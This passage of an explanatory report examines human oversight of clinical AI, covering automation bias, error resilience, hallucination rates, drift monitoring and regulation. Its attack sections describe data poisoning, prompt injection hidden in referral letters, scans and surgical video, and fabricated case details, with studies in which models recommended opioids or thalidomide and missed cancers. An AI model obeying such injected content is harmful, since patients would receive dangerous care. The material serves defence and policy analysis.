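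Randomising doctors, as the Kenyan trial did, avoids this error, although officers in the same clinic could still learn from each other. But this design measures only the overall benefit of four points. It doesn't show that the benefit started at eight points and halved, so the hospital wouldn't know to work on how doctors use the AI. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some doctors the AI throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different times.

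The lung cancer study could have the first problem, because each physician wrote strategies both with and without the AI. A physician who learned from the AI to list alternative treatments might have kept doing so without it, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

### The case for removing the clinician

If the AI alone scores higher than the clinician with the AI, keeping the clinician seems to harm patients. The argument runs as follows:

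1. On this task, the AI alone makes fewer errors than the clinician and AI together.
2. The comparison captures everything the clinician contributes to the decision.
3. The AI's errors are no more harmful, on average, than the errors the pair makes.
4. The AI will perform as well on the hospital's patients as it did in the test.
5. Patients should receive the care that harms them least.
6. Therefore, the hospital should remove the clinician from the decision.

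The first premise is true of some tasks, such as the knee scans, and will probably be true of more as AI improves. The second is false whenever the clinician knows something that the test left out. A written case would give the thin 80-year-old's true weight, which removes a problem that a doctor on the ward could solve by looking at him.

Patient preferences are also hard to include in a test. An answer key may list surgery as the best treatment for a patient who would accept a shorter life to avoid it. Gupta notes that automating diagnosis can't determine whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or even wanted. But the person who discusses the options with the patient doesn't need to recheck a diagnosis that the AI makes more accurately than they do.

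The third premise is the hardest to test because severe errors are rare. In the earlier example, the doctor corrected 40 of the program's errors and introduced 45. Suppose five of the program's 100 errors were tenfold overdoses, and she caught four of them because they looked absurd. Suppose also that the errors she introduced were all doses slightly too low or too high. The pair would make five more errors than the program alone, but four fewer patients would receive a dangerous overdose. If she missed all five overdoses, the argument for removing her would still hold.

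Ordinary studies are too small to show which is more likely. The diagnostic system MIRA was tested on 311 cases. If an AI makes a fatal error once in 10,000 cases, a test of that size has a 97% chance of including no such error. Even the Kenyan trial, with more than 9,000 patients, recorded only six deaths and 27 hospital admissions. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

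Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how closely the test resembles practice. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can do better at complex medical reasoning than people who have access to it, but says such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Some of the evidence for keeping humans has the same weakness. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of several people and several AI systems did best because humans and AI made different kinds of errors, but that research used only written cases.

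Screening offers a fairer test because the AI and the radiologist examine the same image, and cancers diagnosed later show which was right. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's AI with the first radiologist to read each mammogram in Britain's National Health Service. Across 115,973 mammograms, the AI found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed over 39 months, and the first reader found 43.7%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%), so it would recall about nine more healthy women per 1,000. The main comparison was with a single radiologist working without AI, so the results support replacing one reader more than removing all of them.

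The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. Its scores had shifted, so they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a mammogram. A hospital that stopped having radiologists read every scan would therefore still need people to check whether the AI was working as it had in the test.

Even where all the premises hold, a hospital has an alternative to removing the clinician. If reviewers lower accuracy mainly by rejecting correct advice, as in the knee study, the hospital could ask them to override the AI only when they can name a fact it lacked or got wrong. The doctor could still correct the 80-year-old's weight, but she would no longer change a dose on a hunch. A trial that includes the AI alone as a third group should test whether reviewers would keep to this rule and still catch the errors that matter most.

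## Building in resilience to errors

Even a careful doctor misses some of a program's errors, so other parts of the system have to limit the damage. Robustness means that the output stays right when the inputs vary. The antibiotic program should suggest the same dose whether the laboratory reports creatinine as 1.5 mg/dL or as 133 µmol/L, the same amount in another unit. An LLM that changes its recommended dose when a doctor rewords her question is not robust. But the output should change when a relevant medical fact does, because a program that gave every patient the standard dose would often be wrong.

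Fault tolerance means that a fault does not reach the patient. If a dosing program read a creatinine level of 133 µmol/L as 133 mg/dL, it would calculate almost no kidney function and suggest far too little antibiotic. The fault would do no harm if another check rejected the number first. Safe fallback means that care continues when the system is unavailable. During a network failure, the doctor still needs the drug's label, the blood results and enough practice to work out the dose herself.

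According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The article also covers deliberate manipulation.

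The Act does not specify what level is appropriate, and it leaves measurement methods largely to benchmarks that the Commission must encourage. It requires the instructions for use to include the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics. For a program that warns of excessive doses, those metrics should include sensitivity as well as accuracy. These requirements, like the duties on human oversight, will not bind makers of medical devices before August 2028.

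### One request and six layers of protection

Suppose a doctor requests a dose for a thin 80-year-old whose record still lists his old weight of 80 kg. A resilient program would have six layers of protection against this error, including her own review.

| Layer | An error it catches | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | A missing creatinine result, or one of 133 mg/dL | A plausible weight that is out of date |
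| Comparison with the patients in the validation study | A request for a child, when the study included only adults | A patient who is unusual in a way the record doesn't show |
| Output check | A dose above the drug's maximum, or a drug on the patient's allergy list | A permitted dose that is too high for this patient, or an allergy nobody recorded |
| Human review | A recorded weight that doesn't fit the man in the bed | An error that the doctor lacks the time, information or knowledge to notice |
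| Logging | A repeated fault, once someone examines the log | The first wrong doses, and any fault that nobody looks for |
| Switch-off and manual procedure | Further wrong doses after the hospital finds the fault | Doses already given, and mistakes in the manual procedure |

The man's request passes the first three layers because his recorded weight is possible, a man of 80 who weighs 80 kg resembles many people in the validation study, and the standard dose is below the drug's maximum. A stricter output check could lower the limit for patients with poor kidney function, but it would still approve the dose if it estimated his kidney function from the same weight. The doctor is the first layer with another source of information, as long as she looks at the patient as well as the screen.

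Layers of checks protect best when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 20% of wrong doses independently, only 0.8% get past all three. But if all three rely on the patient's recorded weight, an error in that weight can cause them all to miss the same wrong dose. A hospital may therefore gain more from weighing patients on admission than from adding another calculation based on the same record.

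Each check also needs a rule for what happens when a request fails it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, on joint replacement, recommends escalating outputs for patients unlike those the developer studied. Both are sensible, but a hospital has to consider the delay they could cause. If the antibiotic program refused every order without a recent weight, a man with sepsis could wait for treatment while staff looked for scales. The doctor should be able to order a first dose from the label while a nurse weighs the patient.

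The log should record the weight and its date, the program's version, the suggested dose and what the doctor ordered. If the doctor discovers the error, a pharmacist can search for other patients with outdated weights. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Some harm takes longer than that to discover, so a hospital may want to keep its logs longer.

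A log can also provide evidence before the program affects anyone. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which the program runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. The hospital later compares the logged output with what happened to the patients. This avoids automation bias in the comparison, but it can't show how doctors will respond to the advice.

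Switching the program off helps only if the manual procedure works. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a tested fallback even for a pilot. If the program calculates 300 doses a day and each takes four minutes by hand, the hospital needs 20 extra hours of staff time each day the program is off. A rehearsal on one ward would show whether staff can find the dosing tables and still know how to use them. It might also reveal that they copy the patient's weight from the same outdated record the program uses.

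### Fabricated and missing content

Software can check a dose against a limit, but no such limit exists for a summary of a patient's record. An LLM writing the summary may omit something important or include a hallucination, which is a statement with no basis in the record.

In a 2025 evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians assessed 12,999 sentences from LLM-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinated and the omission rate was 3.45%. The researchers judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect the patient's diagnosis or management.

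At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a note of 40 sentences would have a 45% chance of containing at least one hallucination if hallucinations occurred at random. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite another evaluation in which 42% of summaries contained a hallucinated statement. The two results may therefore be closer than they look, although the notes and methods differed.

Omissions are harder to count because people disagree about what a summary should contain. *OmitEHR* (2026) used software to pick out ten possible omissions from each of 25 LLM-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed them. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. But they agreed on only 71 of the 141 omissions that at least one of them considered meaningful.

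Physicians also omit information from their notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in an audit of 50 LLM drafts. When six physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes lacked the item that the LLM draft had omitted. These items may have been unimportant, or the physicians may have missed the same important information as the model.

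Physicians in one experiment were about as bad at catching omissions as false statements, although omissions should be harder to notice. They reviewed LLM-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained planted errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they caught between a quarter and a third of the false statements and a similar share of the omissions.

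Reviewers did better in the emergency department study, whose one fabrication described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One fabrication is weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch others, and an invented splint is easier to notice than an error like a wrong blood test date.

Bedi and colleagues tested software that marks doubtful sentences in a summary and important source sentences that the summary seems to omit. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews. They found 50.4% of the omissions without the marks and 60.3% with them, and the marks did not make reviews take longer. Counting omissions that the software marked as well raised the total to 79.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from omissions that only the software caught, and it would protect patients only if clinicians acted on the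 marks.

The software also saves less reading when the source is long. Bedi and colleagues set it to leave at most 15% of omissions unmarked on average. For radiology reports and transcripts of consultations, it then marked 26% to 29% of the source sentences. For hospital stays, it marked 62% to 66%, which in one set of records meant about 236 sentences per patient. With that much to check, a doctor might prefer to read the whole record.

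Asking another LLM to check the summary is cheaper but unreliable. The best automated checkers in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions. There is also little evidence about how well doctors check AI-drafted notes in ordinary work. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, mostly measure time and effort saved, not whether doctors catch the scribes' errors.

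An error that gets into the record can influence later summaries. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment that added possible diagnoses to patients' records and had LLMs summarise them. A clinician compared 24 pairs of summaries and found that the added diagnosis had carried over in ten, each time as a possibility. A doctor who later reads "possible heart failure" in two documents may take them for two independent opinions. Because the researchers wrote the additions for the test, and the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 truly unsupported, the experiment shows how an error can spread but does not estimate how often this happens.

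Article 15 requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which biased output influences later input, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. The error in this experiment spread through the patient's record and did not depend on the LLMs learning. The article's general resilience requirement might still apply.

### Drift that one clinician cannot see

Drift can also make the antibiotic program worse without anyone changing it. Besides changes in patients and practice, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in equipment, coding systems, disease prevalence and the data from other systems as possible causes. For instance, the laboratory might adopt a new method that gives slightly lower creatinine results, and the program would then rate every patient's kidney function as better than before.

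If the program's error rate rose from 5% to 10%, a doctor who uses it for 20 patients a week would see about two errors a week instead of one. The last column of the table gives the range that would contain the number of errors about 95% of the time if the rate had stayed at 5%.

| | Cases | Errors at 5% | Errors at 10% | Expected range at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor's week | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
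| Small audit | 200 | 10 | 20 | 4 to 16 |
| Large audit | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 81 to 119 |

Even at the old rate, the doctor would see two or more errors in about a quarter of weeks. At the new rate, she would still see at most one error in about 39% of weeks. A hospital that audited 2,000 cases would find about 200 errors instead of about 100, an increase too large to be explained by chance.

Over a year, the doctor would review about 1,000 cases, enough to reveal the change if she noticed and counted every error. But if she approves a wrong dose and the patient recovers anyway, she will probably remember it as correct. An audit therefore needs an answer that doesn't depend on her, for example from a pharmacist who recalculates each dose from a newly measured weight.

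A large audit can still miss a problem in one group. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while becoming less accurate for a particular hospital, type of equipment or patient group. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 patients are over 85 and their error rate rises from 5% to 25%, while everyone else's stays at 5%. Total errors would rise from 100 to 120, barely outside the expected range. Errors among the oldest patients would rise from five to 25, which would be obvious if they were counted separately.

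A hospital can't promptly audit some predictions, such as the risk of death within a year. In the meantime, it can watch for changes in the inputs, such as a sudden fall in average creatinine. As Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* explains, such a change is a reason to examine the program's performance, but it doesn't prove that the program is making more errors, because the patients may be healthier.

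Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing real time monitoring of clinical AI* describes another approach, a monitor for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The monitor measures how closely the software agrees with five independent models on each scan, so it can flag a possible error before anyone knows the right answer. It offers less protection against errors that all six models share, which could happen if a new scanner produced images unlike any they had trained on.

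Updating a model to correct drift may improve it on average but make it worse for some patients. Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institute told Newsbeast that most AI medical devices don't learn from new data after approval, so every improvement requires retraining and validation. His group's framework, AEGIS, sorts each proposed version into one of four categories: approval, conditional approval, referral for clinical review or rejection. A separate alarm covers the version already in use.

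### The Epic sepsis model

A program can also perform badly from the day a hospital installs it. Many American hospitals used a sepsis alarm built into Epic's electronic records software. Cognizant cites a 2021 external validation study in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It performed much worse than Epic had reported and also raised many false alarms. According to Cognizant, the model had no FDA clearance, so only the hospitals oversaw it.

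Finding the missed cases required checking all the patients who developed sepsis and counting how many the model had flagged. Checking alarms at the bedside could not have revealed these cases. Doctors and nurses often recognise sepsis by themselves, so the 67% miss rate doesn't mean that two-thirds of the patients went untreated. But a nurse who trusted the model might have been slower to recognise sepsis when no alarm went off.

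Epic has since revised the model, so the 67% figure is for an older version. In 2022, it began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should fit the model better to each hospital's patients and records, but it also means that hospitals are no longer using quite the same model. A good result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence for the next, and each hospital needs its own test.

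### Oversight after installation

Few published accounts describe such testing continuing once a system is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight after deployment. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes when the software goes live. The finding doesn't quite support this, because a hospital may monitor a system without mentioning it in a paper.

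Other evidence suggests the gap is partly real. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review of 22 studies with an emphasis on the United States, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess their AI's accuracy. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* examined two deployments in Britain's National Health Service and found incomplete local validation and few preset criteria for stopping the system.

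Hospitals have little guidance on how to monitor clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources and found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure and how to analyse it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* also lists working out which measurements should trigger action as a research priority.

A hospital can still set a provisional rule, such as auditing 200 of the antibiotic program's doses each month and investigating if 17 or more are wrong. If the true error rate stayed at 5%, the rule would trigger a needless investigation about once in 40 months. If the rate doubled to 10%, each monthly audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At two minutes per dose, the audit would take a pharmacist just under seven hours a month. The hospital would also have to decide who could switch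 the program off based on the result.

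## Building in resilience to attacks

A monthly audit of 200 doses can reveal that the antibiotic program has become less accurate overall, but it would probably miss an attack that changed the program's advice for one patient. In an attack, someone chooses an input that makes the output wrong, and often makes it look right. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) therefore separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns natural changes such as a different mix of patients.

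Checks that work well against random faults can fail against an attacker. In the earlier example, three independent checks let through 0.8% of wrong doses. An accidental error has one chance to get past them, but an attacker who can practise on a copy of the program might try 300 versions of a false record. If each version has a 0.8% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is about 91%, and the attacker can then use that version on the patient.

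*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attackers could range from criminals seeking a ransom to states trying to disrupt an enemy's hospitals. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence of how often anyone attacks medical AI in this way. The experiments so far measure how easily an attack succeeds once someone attempts it.

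### Points of entry

Data poisoning means planting false material in the data a model learns from or retrieves. This can happen before a hospital buys the model. LLMs learn partly from text on the web, so an attacker may influence one by publishing false medical articles, without access to a hospital's computers.

Many systems also look up guidelines or drug information to answer questions, and a single altered number in those documents could change a dose. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* simulates such tampering by having 21 LLMs choose between a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful change.

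Attackers can also exploit patient records and messages. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model treats them as commands. For example, a referral letter could contain a hidden instruction to leave an allergy out of an LLM's summary. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, injection can also make a poorly secured system reveal confidential records.

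An attacker could hide instructions to an AI model in a medical scan, using text too small or faint for a radiologist to notice. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals receive scans from outside providers on discs or through servers with varying protection.

Finally, connected software can change what the model receives. A malicious browser extension could alter a doctor's question after she has typed it, and a compromised link between the camera and the AI in an operating theatre could alter the video.

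*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that injected instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or carry out tasks. An injection works on a model already in use, while poisoned data has no effect until the next round of training. However, a poisoned model could mislead doctors in every hospital that uses it.

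### A small amount of poison

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in an LLM training dataset. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false material made up 0.001% of the data. In a dataset of a billion words, that would be 10,000 words, or about 20 pages.

The poisoned model's harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them increased by 4.8%. This is a modest rise, but the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a hospital comparing those scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also found that poisoned examples did not markedly reduce general performance when used in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a task. Alber and colleagues' study used only one training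 dataset, as Carew notes in a summary for clinicians.

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that compares an LLM's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items such as a drug and the disease it treats. The defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one flag in five was wrong. That share could be much higher on a ward if harmful answers were rarer there than in the test.

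The screen works best on claims that are false for everyone, such as the claim that a drug cures a disease it does not treat. It would miss the error in giving the thin 80-year-old the standard antibiotic dose, which matches the reference but is too high for him.

### False details in a patient's case

An attacker may be able to mislead a model by planting a false detail in a case, without giving the model any instructions. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, placed one fabricated detail in each of 300 short cases that physicians had validated. A model failed if it accepted the detail as real, for example by explaining the result of a blood test that does not exist. A typing mistake could cause the same failure.

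Across all the models, such failures occurred in 66% of responses on average. A prompt designed to reduce them lowered the rate to 44%. GPT-4o did best; its rate fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's wording varies between runs, did not significantly help.

The group later tested GPT-5 in Omar, Agbareia and colleagues' *New Model, Old Risks* (2025). According to OwnYourAI's *New model, old risks*, a commercial summary of the preprint, GPT-5 failed 65% of the time without the protective prompt and about 8% with it. If these figures are right, GPT-5 was more easily misled than GPT-4o by default but benefited much more from the prompt. A hospital would then need to know which prompt its supplier uses, since it could tell little about safety from the model's name alone.

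False information can also build up over a conversation. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* tested five LLMs on medical exam questions and tried to mislead them over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to as low as 13.5%. Misleading background information often did more damage than directly suggesting a wrong answer. Such information is also a problem for reviewers, because a false sentence in a patient's history is harder to spot than an open demand for a particular diagnosis.

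False claims inserted into real medical documents can also mislead a model. In a study published in February 2026, researchers added a single fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie* reports that existing safeguards did not reliably distinguish fact from fabrication when a claim was written in familiar clinical language.

### Hidden instructions

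*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of the conversations, software secretly added instructions to the patient's message. The instructions promoted an unsuitable treatment, such as an opioid for a tension headache, and some cited invented research or guidelines.

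The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection and in four of 108 without one. With an injection, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations. When the patient then asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection.

In October 2025, the researchers used a refined attack to try to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack succeeded in all five attempts with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about half.

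No clinician took part in the experiment. Almost any doctor would refuse to prescribe thalidomide in pregnancy, but a patient using the model without a doctor might not know the danger. A busy prescriber would be more likely to approve an opioid for a severe cough.

Attacks on images have also worked. Clusmann and colleagues tested four models on images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients, with and without instructions to report that the organ looked healthy. Zhang and colleagues asked questions about 100 short video clips of operations and bowel examinations, such as whether there was bleeding or whether a sponge remained in the abdomen. They displayed a false status message throughout each clip. The table shows the share of cancers found in the first study and of questions answered correctly in the second.

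| Study | Model | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 65% | 30% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 43% |
| | GPT-4o | 78% | 11% |
| | Reka Core | 59% | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 22% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 50% |
| | o4-mini-high | 65% | 24% |
| | Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 16% |

An attack can push a model's accuracy well below chance, whereas a random disturbance might only reduce it to guessing. When clips without bleeding carried a message that bleeding had been detected, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%, compared with about 50% for guessing yes or no.

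Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted attacks better than its predecessor, which suggests newer models may be safer, but it still got half of the questions wrong under attack. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in February 2026 on models released between 2024 and mid-2025, so their figures may not apply to current models.

### Defences and what they protect

Suppose the thin 80-year-old arrives with a referral letter in which someone has hidden an instruction telling the AI to recommend a high antibiotic dose. Several defences could stop the attack or limit the harm.

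**Source control** restricts what the model learns from or consults. A hospital can keep an approved set of guidelines, record who changes them and check that each file still matches the approved version. This protects files such as dosing tables, but the hospital cannot refuse every outside letter. It also has to rely on the developer to control the training data, because its staff could not read it all.

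**Separating instructions from data** addresses the injection itself, since an LLM receives both its task and the letter as text and may confuse the two. A developer could limit the LLM to filling in fixed fields from the letter, such as weight and allergies, and have separate software calculate the dose from them. The hidden instruction could still make the LLM enter a false weight, but not order a different drug.

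Telling the model to be careful offers less protection. Clusmann and colleagues tried instructing the model to behave ethically, using a second copy of the model to check for malicious content, and combining the two. None of these worked on three of the four models. On the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy received the same image, so the hidden text could mislead it too.

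Asking for step-by-step reasoning was also an unreliable defence. In Zhang and colleagues' test of ten clips with bleeding, this prompting raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The false message often corrupted the intermediate steps, such as the model's description of how the blood was flowing. A reviewer who read the reasoning might therefore find a consistent account of something the clip did not show.

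**Least privilege** means giving each program only the access it needs for its task. If the program that reads the letter cannot place orders, open other patients' records or send messages outside the hospital, an attacker who controls its output cannot do these things either. This confines the attack to one patient, although it does not make the summary more accurate.

**Output screening** can compare the recommended dose with a trusted reference, as the knowledge graph does for medical claims. It helps only if the attacker cannot change the reference, and it may fail to detect harmful omissions such as a missing allergy.

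Tamper-evident logs help investigators establish what happened. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint calculated from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later edits an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The hospital should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint in a separate place, because an attacker with full access could otherwise recalculate the whole chain. A log protects the evidence after an attack, but if the program received a false patient weight, the log will contain that false weight.

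**Adversarial testing** before release means trying to attack the system as a criminal would. Both Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require it. A test covers only the attacks the testers think of, so the developer needs to repeat it when new attack methods appear or the model changes.

**An incident plan** specifies who disconnects the program, how staff find other affected patients and how they work without the program. Doctors would calculate doses by hand, as they would after an ordinary failure, but they could no longer assume that the hospital's records are correct, so they would need a copy of the dosing table on paper or on a separate system. The plan also helps with ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a hospital's data and demand payment.

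### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the protection must suit the risks and circumstances. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the clause on threats specific to AI. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

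- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training;
- inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

The clause does not name prompt injection but covers it, because an injected instruction is an input designed to make the model err. Lee and colleagues criticise both European and American rules for lacking requirements on adversarial robustness. This criticism is too harsh on the AI Act, although Article 15 sets no threshold for passing an attack test.

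In 2022, the US Congress added cybersecurity requirements for medical devices to federal law. Before selling a "cyber device", broadly one with software that can connect to the internet, a manufacturer must show reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, says manufacturers must also supply a list of the device's software components and a plan for handling weaknesses found after sale. Missing information can put an application on hold.

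FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, is the agency's current advice on meeting these duties. It covers the design, labelling and documentation of devices. Blue Goat Cyber says it recommends threat models, which set out how someone might attack the device and where data passes between trusted and less trusted parts. For the antibiotic program, a threat model should include letters from outside the hospital. The recommendations are non-binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), but the duties in the statute are mandatory.

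These American duties apply only to devices, so they don't cover exempt decision support software, even if it reads documents that an attacker could alter. A hospital that buys such software would have to put its security requirements in the contract and test for itself whether the software meets them.

### Human approval as a security control

Clusmann and colleagues recommend keeping experts in the loop and having people double-check highly critical decisions. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, conclude that human oversight of the video display is not enough of a safeguard. They found that false text could mislead some models even when it was so small or so similar to a routine equipment reading that a surgical team might not notice it.

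If an attacker only adds false text to a surgical video, the surgeon can still see the bleeding and reject the AI's wrong answer, even if she doesn't notice the text. But if the attacker can alter the picture itself, she may have no other view during keyhole surgery. The security her approval provides therefore depends on her having information that the attacker hasn't changed.

| What the attacker changes | What could reveal the attack | Does human approval help? |
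|---|---|---|
| An LLM's summary, through a hidden instruction in a letter | The patient and the rest of the record | Yes, if the doctor checks them |
| The AI's reading of a scan, through faint text | The scan itself | Yes, if a radiologist reads it properly |
| A kidney test in the patient's record | The laboratory's own copy or a new test | Only if something makes her doubt the result |
| A dosing table that the program and pharmacist both use | The manufacturer's label | Not if they consult only the shared table |
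| The video from inside the abdomen | Pulse, blood pressure and a manual sponge count | Partly, and perhaps too late |

The reviewer must also use her separate source. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had other medical resources and still did worse with planted errors, which are similar to those a successful attack would produce. An attacker could also choose more plausible errors or add an invented guideline to support them. The link beside the recommendation may lead to a document the attacker wrote, so the reviewer should look up the guideline herself.

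Requiring a doctor to sign every order protects prescriptions better than it protects confidential records. A hidden instruction to the LLM cannot change 300 prescriptions before anyone sees them, and one suspicious doctor can alert the hospital. But the LLM could send records to an outsider while it prepares its answer, before the doctor has anything to approve. Preventing that requires limits on the LLM's access, or a separate approval before any data leave the hospital.

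A hospital can make human approval more secure by giving staff a second source of information that does not pass through the AI. The screen could show the original letter beside the LLM's summary, and the pharmacist could use a drug reference that the LLM cannot edit. If a kidney result seems wrong, the pharmacist could phone the laboratory on a number from the hospital directory rather than one in the message reporting it. At three minutes each, calls for 300 doses a day would take 15 hours, so the hospital might reserve them for drugs whose overdose could cause serious harm.

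## Human review in medicine manufacture and drug safety monitoring

An inspector who checks vials of the same antibiotic at the factory never meets a patient, unlike a pharmacist, who can phone the laboratory or look at the patient if a kidney result seems doubtful. The inspector decides whether each vial meets a specification that the company fixed in advance, following a procedure that the company had to validate, or prove would work, before anyone used it. A doctor may depart from a guideline for an unusual patient, but if the inspector departs from her procedure, the company has to record a deviation and investigate it.

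A named person also answers for each batch. In the EU, this is the Qualified Person, who certifies the batch before the manufacturer releases it. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* lists this certification among the core requirements of the EU's veterinary rules of July 2026, which turned earlier guidance into directly applicable law. The Qualified Person relies on records that other people, and increasingly software, have produced, rather than inspecting every vial. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui et al., 2025) describes batch release and deviation handling as areas where AI commonly recommends and people decide. If a recommendation is based on 10,000 inspections that a model did alone, the Qualified Person's decision can hardly be more reliable than the evidence that the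 model works.

### Models that draft Annex 22 would allow

The EU's planned GMP annex on AI, Annex 22, is mostly about that evidence. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicine inspectorates, consulted on a draft from July to October 2025. The six-page draft would supplement Annex 11, which covers computerised systems.

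Under the draft, critical GMP applications may use only static, deterministic models. A static model doesn't learn while in use. If an inspector corrects how the model classified a vial, the correction can't change how it classifies the next one, though the company may later use the correction to train a new version. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. An LLM is usually probabilistic instead, because it picks each word partly at random from a range of likely ones.

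Under the draft, generative AI, including LLMs, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A manufacturer may use it in other applications if qualified and trained staff are responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose. The draft's term for this arrangement is human-in-the-loop.

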